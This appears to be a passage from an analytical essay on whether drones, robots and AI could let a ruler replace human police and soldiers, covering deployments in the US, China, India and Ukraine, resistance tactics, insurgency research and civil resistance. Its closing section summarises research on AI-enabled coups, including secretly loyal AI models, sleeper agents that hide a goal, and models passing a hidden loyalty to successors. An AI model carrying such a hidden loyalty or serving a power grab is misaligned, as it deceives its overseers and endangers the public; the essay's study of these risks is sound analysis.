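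The worse the alternative looks, the less time such doubts would hold a ruler back. A ruler with a loyal army loses little by waiting another year for better tests, but one who expects the army to mutiny might prefer almost any machine, particularly if there is a small chance that the robots would betray him and a large chance that his officers would. But that ruler would also have to trust the few engineers who understood the robots, who would be best placed to plant a hidden loyalty in them.

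## Whether drones and remotely operated machines would be enough

A ruler who couldn't get trustworthy general-purpose robots might try to make do with drones and other simpler machines. American police already send drones to emergency calls, wheeled robots direct traffic in China, and Russian soldiers have surrendered to machines whose operators were miles away. The usefulness of such machines depends on the task, but if they could do most of an enforcer's work, the delay after human-level AI might be much shorter than the time needed to develop good robotic hands or build millions of humanoids.

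| Task | Machines in use now | Is remote operation enough? | General-purpose robot needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Police drones, routinely | Yes | No |
| Identifying | Cameras that read number plates or spot traffic offences, routinely | Yes | No |
| Warning | Traffic robots in a few Chinese cities, routinely | Yes | No |
| Dispersing | Drones that drop tear gas, in a few reported cases | Only with officers on the ground, unless the ruler is willing to kill | To move people who won't leave |
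| Blocking | Armed ground robots in Ukraine, occasionally | Yes, if the machine may shoot | To check vehicles and bags |
| Killing | Drones, routinely in war | Yes | No |
| Searching homes | Drones that look inside buildings | Only for a quick look | Yes |
| Arresting | None, though soldiers have surrendered to robots | Only if the person gives in | Yes, for anyone who resists |
| Guarding prisoners | Cameras and electric locks | For watching and locking doors | For searches, fights and medical care |

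### Police drones and patrol robots

Police in parts of the United States now routinely use drones to watch from the air. Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018 and has flown more than 25,000 missions, according to Fernández, in *Called 911?*. The drones arrive in 97 seconds on average, and the police department says they resolve roughly one in five calls without a patrol. Many other places could follow. TechSpot's *First-responder drones are spreading rapidly across the US* (2026) reports that over 1,000 public safety agencies had the necessary federal waivers by February 2026. Regulators had issued more waivers in the previous ten months than in the seven years before that, though a waiver only gives an agency permission to start.

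These programmes still need pilots. In Dallas, police officers fly the drones, which have flown to more than 2,000 incidents since 20 May 2026 from eight docks on fire station roofs, according to Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program*. Each dock serves a two-mile radius, so a few dozen could cover the whole city.

Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, led a randomised trial of police drones in Philadelphia and in Montgomery County, Maryland. Fernández reports that the drones arrived roughly two minutes faster than the usual response for calls such as a shop theft in progress. But arriving sooner doesn't mean replacing an officer. Even by Chula Vista's own figures, about four calls in five still needed a patrol, and the rest were presumably the easiest.

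In China, some street robots already work without a pilot. The company SUPCON has had 15 traffic robots at intersections in Hangzhou since May 2026. They move on wheels and work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control, according to Reuters' *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). SUPCON claims that they have issued over 170,000 warnings and helped cut riding without a helmet and crossing stop lines by over 40%, but Reuters couldn't verify those numbers. The robots have no guns and no power of arrest, so a cyclist can ignore a warning and ride on.

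Other Chinese deployments mix police work with publicity. Chengdu sent four-legged, wheeled and humanoid robots on patrol with human officers in June 2025, according to Xinhua's *AI-powered "RoboCops" take up traffic duties in Chinese cities* (2026). In September 2026, the Bantian area opened a robot police station with humanoids, robot dogs, drones and driverless patrol cars. NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force* (2026) reports that one of the humanoids on patrol there is 1.38 metres tall, about the height of a ten-year-old, and that the authorities say the machines will assist officers rather than replace them. A popular video of a humanoid walking ahead of two officers in a tourist area mostly showed a demonstration, according to Mehr News' *روبات حافظ امنیت شهری در چین می شود*. SUPCON had nearly 50 traffic robots in about eight cities by August and expected almost 200 by the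 end of the year, while China has around two million police.

### Tear gas from the air

Indian police dropped tear gas from drones during farmers' protests in Haryana in February 2024. Police in Chandigarh copied the idea on 15 August 2026, after a few marchers reached the barricades with swords, according to Hindustan Times' *Faced with swords, Chandigarh police use drones to drop tear gas shells*. An operator with a clear view of the crowd opens a clamp on the drone, and the shell bursts about four seconds later. The drone can lift at least 7 kg and a shell weighs around 200 grams, so a better release mechanism might let it carry 30 or more. But officers threw most of that day's 100 shells by hand. They also relied on three layers of barricades, some of which protesters pulled away with tractors.

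Videos from Tirana, Albania, appear to show drones dropping tear gas on anti-government protesters on 28 November 2026. The government has not confirmed the drone use, according to UNN's *In Albania, security forces used drones to drop tear gas grenades* (2026). Protesters brought down at least one drone and smashed it in the street, according to Kosmo's *Polizei setzt Tränengas-Drohnen ein* (2026). Police on the ground used tear gas and water cannons against people throwing rocks and petrol bombs, and stopped vehicles on the main roads into the city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clashes erupt in Albania’s capital* (2026).

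In both cities, the drones supported a line of officers. The drones can reach the middle of a crowd that officers couldn't safely enter, but if people put on masks and stay, someone still has to drag them away. A ruler willing to kill would need the officers less, and drones already kill on a very large scale.

### Ukraine's drones and ground robots

Ukraine made nearly five million drones in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity, the Institute for Economics and Peace's website. Unmanned systems cause about 80% of Russian casualties, according to Verkkouutiset's *Robotit eivät vuoda verta* (2026). Armies elsewhere also use drones heavily. The institute counted 364 drone strikes worldwide in 2018 and more than 42,000 in 2025.

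Ground robots kill far fewer people than drones do, but their work is closer to an enforcer's. In the summer of 2025, a Ukrainian unit sent several small robots, each carrying 30 kg of explosives, towards a trench where the army had already lost soldiers. A drone dropped a bomb, one robot blew itself up and the others waited nearby. Two Russians held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, then walked to the Ukrainian lines, according to Deccan Herald's *Killer robots*. The unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, calls this the first time that machines stormed a position and took prisoners without infantry. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026), in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, note that his claim is hard to corroborate.

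No machine had to search the two men, tie their hands or carry them. If one of them had sat down and refused to move, the operators could only have killed him or left him there.

Late in 2025, Zinkevych's corps reported that a single robot with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days. Crews serviced and reloaded it every 48 hours, or about 22 times, according to Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*. This was exceptional, as most ground robots last about a day before their batteries run out or the enemy destroys them. When robots clear a trench, soldiers usually have to go in afterwards to hold it. Forbes' *Ukrajinska jedinica koja se sastoji isključivo od robota* gave one reason in December 2024, after Ukraine's first all-robot assault. Holding a trench requires close attention through long periods when nothing happens, which is difficult for a pilot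 watching through a robot's sensors. AI could stay attentive, but its robots would still break down.

Monthly ground-robot missions rose from 2,900 in November 2025 to over 9,000 in March 2026. They passed 25,000 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, so they have doubled about every three months. It is less clear how many of these missions involved fighting. Deccan Herald describes the March missions as armed, while Verkkouutiset describes them as supply runs and evacuations. Ground robots completed 22,000 missions of every kind in the first quarter, so 9,000 was probably the total for March. If so, the March missions can't all have been armed.

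Larger robot attacks have had mixed results. *28 robots for an assault?* (Defence24, 2026) reports that Russian sources claim to have repelled an assault by 28 armed ground robots near Lyman in October 2026, though Ukraine's command hadn't confirmed it by early November. Ukraine recovered 277 square kilometres in the same area during Operation Vivaldi, an offensive in which robots cleared mines, carried supplies and attacked fortifications. The retired Australian general Mick Ryan emphasises in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (2026) that the robots worked alongside infantry without replacing it.

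Buildings are especially difficult for drones. In February 2026, Russian soldiers occupied a school in the city of Kupiansk and hung nets over the windows to keep drones out. Operators in a distant city sent robots that fired rockets at the school and then exploded in or beside it. The building collapsed with at least nine soldiers inside. Police couldn't use this method to take a suspect alive or search a house for documents.

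### How many operators would a ruler need?

Remotely operated machines can keep people out of danger without reducing how many are needed. Oleksandr Yabchanka, a Ukrainian captain, said in 2025 that each ground robot needs a crew, according to Verkkouutiset's *Näin taistelurobotit moukaroivat hyökkääjää*. He said his side had so far reduced the risk to its soldiers but not their number.

Suppose a ruler wants $M$ machines on duty at every moment and one operator can run $k$ of them. Like a guard post, a control desk needs just over four people ($168/40 = 4.2$) to staff it around the clock. If repairs again take an hour for every 100 hours of work, the number of loyal people required is

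$$L = \frac{4.2M}{k} + 0.042M.$$

With 100,000 machines on duty, the result is as follows.

| Machines per operator | Operators | Operators and technicians |
|---|---|---|
| One-third (a crew of three for each machine) | 1,260,000 | 1,264,200 |
| 1 | 420,000 | 424,200 |
| 5 | 84,000 | 88,200 |
| 20 | 21,000 | 25,200 |
| 200 | 2,100 | 6,300 |

Most routine use today is near the top of the table. In Dallas, an officer flies each drone, although newer systems let one operator oversee several. The bottom row comes from a demonstration in which one person controlled more than 200 drones, according to Vision of Humanity. Once an operator can run more than 100 machines, technicians outnumber operators, and raising $k$ further reduces staffing only slightly.

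A ratio of machines to operators that works on a quiet day may also fail in a crisis. If each machine needs a person's attention for one minute an hour, an operator can look after 60, and 7,000 operators working in shifts can run all 100,000 machines. If protests break out everywhere and each machine needs 15 minutes an hour, an operator can handle only four. Even if all 7,000 operators came to work at once, they could run just 28,000 machines. The other 72,000 would have to wait or act without supervision.

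The ruler would cope better with an uprising in a single city, because operators can switch between cities in seconds, while troops have to travel. Operators could also work far from the crowd, with no friends or relatives in it. The soldiers who mutinied in Petrograd had stood in front of the demonstrators the day before. An operator who sees people only on a screen might find it easier to fire, and a ruler who needed only a few thousand operators could choose them carefully for loyalty. But each refusal would matter more, because if each operator ran 200 machines, ten refusals would leave 2,000 machines idle until others took over.

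### When AI takes the controls

For machines that people already control remotely, replacing the operator may require no change to the machine. A drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands, and an AGI in Binder's sense could take the pilot's place. The drones could already be in storage, in which case the delay before an AGI could do the watching and killing would be little more than the time needed to write and test the software and find enough computer chips to run it.

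A drone needs an onboard processor to keep working after it loses its radio link, perhaps because of jamming, but adding one is cheap. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian company sells navigation modules for $50 to $100. Fitting one to every drone that Ukraine made in 2025 would have cost at most about $500 million. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, found that software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight raises hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%. One or two drones can then do what used to take eight or nine, and their pilots need less skill.

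Such software still leaves the choice of target to a person. CSIS found that no system in Ukraine could find, select and attack targets entirely alone, while Vision of Humanity reports that Russia has fielded fully autonomous combat drones. The two sources may mean different things by "fully autonomous". Narrow software might be able to run such attacks before AGI exists, in which case there would be no delay between AGI and drones that can kill without a human operator. But searching and arresting people requires hands, which a software update can't add to a quadcopter.

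Zinkevych, who has more experience with armed robots than almost anyone, thinks a person must always make the final decision. According to Kottasová and colleagues, he asks how anyone could be sure an AI would tell friend from foe. A ruler would have the same worry, since loyal troops and rebels might wear the same uniform.

Requiring human approval for killings might not take many people. In Gaza, an Israeli AI system called Lavender flagged about 37,000 potential targets, and analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each recommendation, according to Vision of Humanity. At that speed, checking the whole list would take about 206 hours, or one eight-hour day for 26 people. A ruler could surely find 26 people who would approve everything. Human review restrains a ruler only if reviewers have the time to investigate and the freedom to refuse.

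### Could a ruler govern by drone?

One view is that machines could keep a population obedient through terror alone. Killing is the task machines do best, and a threat can control far more people than the ruler ever attacks. If a drone killed one person for breaking a curfew, thousands of others might stay indoors. Arrests might also become less necessary, because a ruler could order suspects to walk to a police station while a drone followed overhead, much as the two Russians walked to the Ukrainian lines.

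The opposing view is that ruling requires people on the ground. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, thinks ground robots would struggle to hold territory and compares them to tanks without infantry. Kirichenko argues that soldiers still have to clear and hold towns after small enemy groups slip in. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, also thinks current robots cannot replace people at scale.

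These judgements come from a war between two armies that both have drones. Soldiers in a bunker have weapons, training and supplies, while ordinary people have to go out for food. Drones would therefore probably work better against an unarmed crowd than they have against infantry, at least for keeping people off the streets.

Unless the economy can run without human labour, a ruler needs people to work as well as stay off the streets. Killing the technicians at a power station during a general strike doesn't restore the power, whereas technicians taken prisoner can agree to return to work or name their friends. Terror also depends on people believing they will be safe if they obey. If drones often killed the wrong person, staying at home would offer little protection, and some people would decide they had nothing to lose by rebelling.

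A more workable arrangement would combine machines with a small number of loyal officers. Machines could then replace most human enforcers even if they couldn't arrest anyone. Suppose 20,000 officers work in teams of four, with drones finding suspects and protecting the officers. If each team makes two arrests a day for 250 days a year, together they would make 2.5 million arrests a year. A state that used to have two million police would have kept only 1% of them.

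For a small force to be enough, the machines would have to take over nearly everything else that police do, but Chula Vista's drones save officers from going to only one call in five. The small force would also be least adequate when a ruler needed it most, during a mass protest. If half a million people filled the capital, 5,000 teams working at their usual rate could arrest only 10,000 of them in a day. The ruler would have to use tear gas, kill people or wait for them to go home.

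### Could worker robots become police overnight?

A country might acquire robot enforcers without setting out to build them. RethinkX's *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026) argues that any country with enough robots to run its economy also has, in effect, a standing robot force. With new software and equipment, a robot that stocks shelves could guard a perimeter instead. RethinkX, a think tank that studies how new technologies disrupt industries, expects that such a workforce could switch roles "in an afternoon".

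No country has 50 million capable robots yet. Denain and Rivière judge that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work, and Stanford University research cited by Vision of Humanity found that AI-powered robots still fail nine in ten everyday tasks. But if a country did have 50 million, it could move three million to security and leave the other 94% at their jobs.

Some of those robots could switch to guard duty very quickly, perhaps in an afternoon, because walking along a fence and reporting intruders is much like checking shelves in a warehouse. Preparing them to make arrests would take longer. A robot that lifts hospital patients would have learned to handle a human body gently, but hardly any civilian job would teach it to hold someone who was fighting back. Developers would have to train and test that skill separately, though they could do so in secret long before the ruler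 needed it.

The robots' bodies might need changes too. Few employers would pay for a warehouse robot that could survive bricks and burning petrol. RethinkX acknowledges that combat would require weapons, tougher machines and secure communications. Its examples of robots that have already made the switch to military use are tests and demonstrations with specially equipped machines, including a robot dog that carried a rifle in a Chinese military exercise in 2024.

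Integrating the robots into a police force would also take work. Zhang Guibing, an executive at the Chinese robot maker AiMOGA, expects exporting police robots to be more complicated than exporting cars, Reuters reports. The robots would need to work with local police computer systems, have certificates and comply with data-protection rules. A ruler could waive the certificates and the rules, but the robots would still need a way to receive orders and tell officers from suspects.

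Getting control of the robots could be the hardest part of replacing human enforcers. Companies and households would own most of them, and the makers, some of them foreign, would control the software updates. Engineers at those makers could refuse to release an update that turned their products into police. But far fewer people would be able to refuse than in a police force, and a ruler might be able to threaten or replace them within days. A government that already controlled the makers wouldn't need to threaten or replace them.

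A civilian workforce of tens of millions of robots probably wouldn't produce the first robot police force, because a determined ruler could build a few million machines for the purpose sooner. Civilian robots would matter more in countries that had chosen not to build a robot police force. A ruler there could turn the robots in warehouses and hospitals into guards before citizens had time to organise against it.

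## How resistance could slow automated coercion

A ruler who used machines against the public would also have to deal with people damaging or obstructing them. In recent years, protesters have pulled down sensors, crowds have burned driverless cars, and Ukrainians have hung netting over an entire town. Even if resistance destroys few machines, it can prolong the ruler's dependence on human enforcers by making the machines too unreliable to replace them.

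### Lampposts and driverless cars

On 24 August 2019, masked protesters in Hong Kong toppled a "smart" lamppost and damaged 19 others, according to CNN (2019). The city had installed 50 of a planned 400, with cameras and sensors to collect data on traffic, weather and pollution. The lampposts could also track what the cameras picked up, but officials insisted that nobody had ever switched that function on. Soon after the attack, a contractor left the project, citing attempts to intimidate its employees' families. The attack may not be the only cause of the project's troubles, because the government had already put some functions on hold in July, according to South China Morning Post's *Why are Hong Kong protesters targeting lamp posts*.

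The protesters damaged 40% of the installed posts, but they didn't keep cameras out of the city for long. By the end of 2025 the authorities had about 11,000 surveillance cameras and planned to have 60,000, according to RTHK's *Police hope to adopt CCTV facial recognition this year* (2026). Much of this expansion followed a national security crackdown, when few people would have dared to damage a lamppost. Masks gave protesters some protection from cameras until October 2019, when the government banned masks at protests. Biometric Update's *Hong Kong to increase the number of facial recognition cameras* reports that police have arrested more than 10,000 people over the protests.

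Attacks on driverless cars in American cities have had even less effect. In San Francisco in 2023, activists immobilised driverless taxis with traffic cones, but each car was stuck only until someone removed the cone. That August, the state regulator let the companies expand. A crowd burned a Waymo taxi in the city's Chinatown in February 2024, and people burned several more in Los Angeles in June 2025 during protests against immigration raids. Waymo suspended service in the area, then resumed it and kept expanding. Its rival Cruise took its cars off the streets, but only after one of them dragged a pedestrian and California suspended its permits.

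### Jamming, nets and decoys in Ukraine

Jamming was one of Ukrainians' most effective early defences against Russian attack drones. A jammer drowns out the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so the pilot loses the picture or the controls. Jamming worked so well that Russian developers had to find other ways to control their drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*.

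Nets are much simpler. They catch a drone's propellers, and they work whether a person or an AI is flying it. Nets now cover the whole town of Izium (Michigan Public, 2026). Ukraine's transport troops protected 534 km of road with nets in 2025 (ArmyInform, *In 2025, the State Special Transport Service installed more than 534 km*, 2026) and another 1,066 km by the summer of 2026 (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine has netted over 1,000 kilometers of road*, 2026). The government wants 4,000 km by the end of the year and has set aside an extra 1.6 billion hryvnias (a little under $40 million) for it (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Ukraine to equip another 4,000 km of roads with anti-drone protection*, 2026).

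MOST, a local news site, reports that the governor of Kherson, a city close to the front line, claimed no drone had ever flown through its net tunnels. Some larger drones had pierced nets, but they fell onto the road without reaching their targets. The governor has an obvious reason to reassure residents. London Loves Business' *How Kherson is building a 200km sky shield against Russia’s drone lab* says Russian drones burn holes in the netting, so crews often have to replace a stretch within days. Nets have therefore worked for longer than most electronic defences, but only with constant repair.

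Decoys make defenders waste resources on false targets. Russia sends cheap drones that force Ukraine to use up expensive air defences, according to *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025). Decoys remain useful as long as the defender can't tell them from real weapons or can't shoot them down cheaply. A robot police force that had to investigate every false alarm would have a similar problem.

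Civilians have mostly had to adapt to drones by hiding. Kherson residents interviewed for *A 'human safari'* (Tokariuk, 2025) said they shelter under trees and stay indoors on clear days. This saves lives, but it wouldn't help people resist a ruler who wanted to keep them off the streets.

### How long a countermeasure lasts

When one side in Ukraine fields a new weapon, the other studies it, finds a weakness and fields a countermeasure, which the weapon's makers then try to defeat. Several people who follow or supply the war have estimated how long each round takes, including contributors to The Strategist, an Australian defence commentary site, and CEPA, an American think tank. Breaking Defense quotes officers at a conference on electronic warfare, and IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* follows the Estonian drone maker KrattWorks.

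| Source | What goes out of date | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The Strategist | New battlefield technology, 2022 | About 7 months |
| The Strategist | The same, 2023 | 5 to 6 months |
| The Strategist | The same, 2024 | 3 to 4 months |
| The Strategist | The same, early 2025 | 4 to 6 weeks |
| IEEE Spectrum | KrattWorks' first drones in Ukraine, 2022 | 3 months (the company expected 6) |
| CEPA, analyst Samuel Bendett | Drones and defences against them | 2 weeks to 3 months |
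| Breaking Defense, British air commodore | One version of a system, before its next upgrade | 8 weeks |
| Breaking Defense, Ukrainian officer | Drone designs | 2 months |

These are informed guesses about slightly different things, and an obsolete drone may still work some of the time. But they all put a design's useful life at weeks or months, much less than governments usually take to approve one. The Ukrainian nonprofit Dignitas waited nine months for officials to certify a mobile drone repair workshop, even though it had helped write the criteria, according to The Strategist. At the pace of early 2025, equipment would have gone through six to nine generations in that time.

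A new method of control can keep its advantage much longer than an upgrade can. Fibre-optic drones unwind a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio link to jam. Russian use of them surged in the autumn of 2024, according to CEPA's *A new and more deadly drone on Russia’s battlefields*. In January 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief said his side was still "catching up", Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reports. Russia's lead had by then lasted about 15 months. Other drones can cut the cables when they cross them, so most fibre-optic drones also carry a backup radio, according to Euromaidan Press' *China’s fiber optics just made Ukraine’s drone advantage disappear* (2025).

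Autonomy also makes jamming less effective. KrattWorks' newest drones use a neural network to navigate from camera images, so they can keep flying when the radio fails. In *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, Horowitz counts greater autonomy among the advances that have helped Ukraine reverse recent Russian gains. A police robot that carried its own AI wouldn't need a radio link for every movement, so by the time AGI existed, people resisting such robots might have to rely mainly on physical obstacles.

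### Which side would faster AI research help?

Suppose the resistance needs $r$ weeks to find a new weakness in the ruler's machines, and the ruler then needs $g$ weeks to fix it. If the machines are useless until the fix arrives, they work for a share of the time equal to

$$\frac{r}{r+g}.$$

Suppose the resistance takes eight weeks to find each new way to disable the ruler's machines, and the ruler takes eight weeks to counter it. The machines then work half the time. If AI cuts the ruler's time to one week, they work 89% of the time. If the resistance also gets good AI and needs only one week, the share falls back to half. Real countermeasures rarely disable every machine, but the example shows that the outcome depends on how fast each side adapts relative to the other.

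A ruler would have large advantages in a software race against the resistance. Robots would film every attempt to defeat them, AI could look for a fix in simulation, and an update could reach the whole force within days. The ruler might also keep the best AI from the public, leaving the resistance with only the models people could run privately, and surveillance might reveal who was running them.

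Fixes that need new hardware would take longer. If three million robots each needed a new sensor and suppliers could make 200,000 a week, the refit would take 15 weeks, however quickly AI had designed the part. But a state with many factories can learn to change hardware quickly. Russia has repeatedly redesigned its Geran attack drone, with parallel factories running competing design programmes, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*.

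Money and better technology don't guarantee a lead over an opponent. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) examines American military records of nearly 95,000 events involving improvised bombs in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2014. The United States spent about $4 billion a year on research into countermeasures, yet bombs were as likely to go off at the end of the period as at the beginning, and those that did were just as damaging. In the paper's model, an attack's chance of success is the attacker's capability divided by the two sides' combined capability, so the chance stays the same if both sides double their capability. Each side also learns from equipment that the other can't hide. The bombs would probably have become more effective without the spending, so Trebbi and colleagues don't conclude that it was wasted.

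But human researchers did that work. If AI had made only the American side ten times faster, the insurgents would probably have fallen behind. Faster AI research therefore seems likely to favour a ruler, unless the resistance has a foreign backer with good AI.

### Why mechanised armies lose to insurgents

Machines that nobody can stop may still be bad at controlling a population. Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, studied 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Great powers won 81% of these wars before the First World War but only 40% afterwards. Other states' win rate fell from 80% to 33%.

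Lyall and Wilson attribute much of the decline to vehicles. Nineteenth-century armies took their food from local people, often by force, and so learned who held power in each place and who could be bribed or threatened. Modern armies bring fuel and spare parts from home, live on isolated bases and drive past the people they are supposed to control. They suffer from what Lyall and Wilson call "information starvation". Soldiers who can't tell rebels from bystanders punish both, which gives bystanders less reason to stay out of the rebellion.

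To test this, Lyall and Wilson compared armies by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in the year before each war. Between 1918 and 2005, going from the least mechanised quarter of armies to the most mechanised roughly halved a government's expected chance of winning, with other factors held constant. The plausible range for this reduction is 7% to 89%. After 1945, governments that deployed more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while the others won 41 of 103. This comparison is less convincing because governments may send helicopters to the wars that are hardest to win.

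To look for the cause, Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions that worked side by side in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had one vehicle for every 10 soldiers and mostly patrolled by vehicle. The 101st Air Assault Division had one for every 68 and mostly patrolled on foot. Weekly tips from local people to the 101st rose from none to about 370 in eight months. It arrested 11 people a day and faced about five attacks a day. The 4th arrested 33 people a day, many of them innocent, and was attacked at the highest known rate of any American division in Iraq. It also had to control Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace, which may explain part of the difference.

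Patrolling on foot led to more deaths. The 101st, which patrolled on foot, lost 84 soldiers, while the 4th lost 34. A ruler could have robots walk the streets all day and lose only machines. But soldiers told Lyall and Wilson that people talked to them partly because the soldiers shared their risks, which a robot can't do.

Later research by Van Wie, an American infantry officer, and Jacob Walden, however, found that mechanised units in Iraq between 2004 and 2008 caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot. They suggest that crews behind armour had time to check their targets. In Ramadi, which had close to 100 attacks a day, an armoured brigade used tanks to clear out insurgents, then set up 12 outposts and sent more soldiers out on foot. Violence fell steadily over nine months. Van Wie concludes that how an army uses its vehicles matters more than how many it has.

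*Rage and the Machines* (Mehrl 2023) examined conflicts worldwide from 1989 to 2016 and found no link between how mechanised armies were and how many civilians governments killed. Rebels killed more civilians when they faced more mechanised armies, perhaps because weaker rebels had to rely more on coercion. If robots had the same effect, an armed revolt against them could be especially dangerous for the people the rebels claimed to defend.

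#### Could surveillance replace local knowledge?

Lyall and Wilson think no technological shortcut can replace contact with local people. But when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, no army could use AI to listen to every call, recognise every face and compare the results with tax and medical records. An army with AI could also question people in their own language, which few American soldiers in Iraq could do.

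Rare targets are still hard to pick out. Suppose 5,000 rebels live in a city of five million, and a system flags 99% of the rebels and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 4,950 rebels and 49,950 innocent people, so only 9% of its suspects would be rebels. A ruler who arrested them all would make the same mistake as the 4th Infantry Division. One official estimated that about 80% of the prisoners one of its brigades took were innocent.

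A second, equally accurate check would raise the share of rebels among those flagged to 91% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. In practice, the two checks would often make the same mistakes. A rebel's brother might visit the same house, call the same numbers and share the same surname, so both checks could flag him. More data would therefore help less than it would if the mistakes were unrelated, though AI could also investigate each suspect far more thoroughly than an army could.

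Surveillance would probably solve much of the information problem for a ruler at home, who already has official records and permanent control of the phone network. It would be less useful for predicting what people might do if they stopped being afraid, because people who know that machines are monitoring them will hide their opinions. A revolt could therefore surprise the ruler as much as anyone else.

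### Armed rebels and unarmed crowds

Armed rebels can hide and adopt new weapons. The Azawad Liberation Front, a rebel group in Mali, has reportedly used fibre-optic drones. But rebels usually need outside help to keep up. In Lyall and Wilson's data for 1918 to 2005, a government's chance of winning was 87% lower when rebels had both foreign aid and a refuge in a neighbouring country than when they had neither. Ukraine has even greater advantages, including an army, a budget and powerful allies, so we can infer little from its record about how long a city's residents could hold out alone against robots.

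Unarmed crowds can't conceal themselves in the same way, because a mass protest works only if people see it. Cameras can record who came, and police can visit the protesters at home weeks later. A crowd has no factory to make countermeasures and no troops to repair its nets. Its advantages are its size and that enforcers may not want to hurt it.

### What protesters lose when enforcers can't defect

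In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, end an occupation or break away from a state. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that non-violent campaigns attract more people from more parts of society, including friends and relatives of soldiers and officials. Soldiers also have less reason to fear an unarmed crowd, so they are more likely to refuse orders or change sides.

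The larger a protest is, the more likely an officer is to know someone in it. If 1% of a population protests and an officer knows 150 people chosen at random, the chance that he knows at least one protester is $1-0.99^{150}$, or about 78%. Real acquaintances aren't random, and rulers take advantage of that. Sharon Nepstad's 2013 comparison of Arab Spring uprisings contrasts Egypt, where the army abandoned President Mubarak, with Bahrain, where the security forces stayed loyal. Bahrain's rulers had recruited heavily from the Sunni minority and from abroad, while most of the protesters were Shia. Saudi troops also came to the monarchy's aid, and the uprising failed. Robots would be the extreme case of this strategy, because they wouldn't know anyone in the crowd.

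Some people doubt that non-violence itself explains the higher success rate. People may choose non-violence where the government is already weak, and historians may overlook peaceful movements that failed early. Non-violent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth's 2020 article *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* found that fewer than 34% had succeeded since 2010, compared with 8% of violent campaigns. Governments became better at dealing with non-violent campaigns long before any government had robot police.

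Strikes could still work without defections from the security forces. By the end of 1978, strikes had halted Iran's oil exports, and the Shah left the country in January. The army declared itself neutral the following month, so it is hard to tell what the strikes would have achieved against forces that couldn't defect. Once AI could do office work, much of the protesters' remaining power would come from skilled physical workers, such as electricians.

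Protesters could also appeal to the technicians who repair the robots, although a ruler would probably have chosen them for loyalty. Suppliers can be vulnerable to pressure too. The contractor on Hong Kong's lamppost project left under pressure, but that pressure reportedly included threats to people's families.

Support from abroad might be the hardest form of resistance for a ruler to suppress. Foreign governments could refuse to sell parts, and foreign companies could withhold software updates. Russia, for example, gets much of the equipment for its jam-resistant drones from China, according to Euromaidan Press. A ruler who depended on imported robots could lose the use of many of them within months if the supplier's government sided with the protesters. Such an embargo would do little harm to a country that made its own chips, magnets and motors, so its citizens would have to rely mainly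 on stopping work.

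## Whether a seizure of power would need robots at all

Nets and jammers would do little against someone who took power without robots. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes four ways to seize a country with automated forces and two that could work while soldiers are still human. If AI can help someone take over with human soldiers, the danger could start years before robots can replace those soldiers.

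*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview from August 2025, describes the two main kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers suddenly occupy important buildings and declare themselves in charge. In an executive coup, a head of state gradually removes the checks on his power, for instance by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's best example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

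Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as political strategy, weapons design and hacking. Such AI is closer to superintelligence than to AGI, so some of the routes to power they describe might become available only partway through the delay.

### Loyalty and access

Anyone planning a coup today has to win over other people, who may refuse or reveal the plan. Forethought identifies three ways AI could reduce that need: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

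Singular loyalty means AI systems openly put one leader's orders first. An American president could argue that armies already work this way, since he is commander-in-chief and today's drones don't check whether an order is legal. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch and insists that it prioritize his directives, with minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the courts let him go ahead.

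A secretly loyal AI system pretends to serve its owner while working for someone else. Forethought worries most about the heads of AI companies. Suppose a chief executive has replaced his researchers with AI systems that obey him. He could tell them to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and each model could pass that loyalty to its successor, until one designed software for the army. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But Forethought considers today's deception basic and easy to discover, and thinks it would currently be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a major model without anyone noticing.

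Exclusive access means a few people have far better AI than everyone else. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company might run 1 to 10 billion copies of an advanced system. If each copy worked five times as many hours as a person, together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate assumes the AI needs no more computing power than a human brain. If it needed a thousand times more, the copies would do the work of 5 to 50 million people, which is still far more than any opponent could hire.

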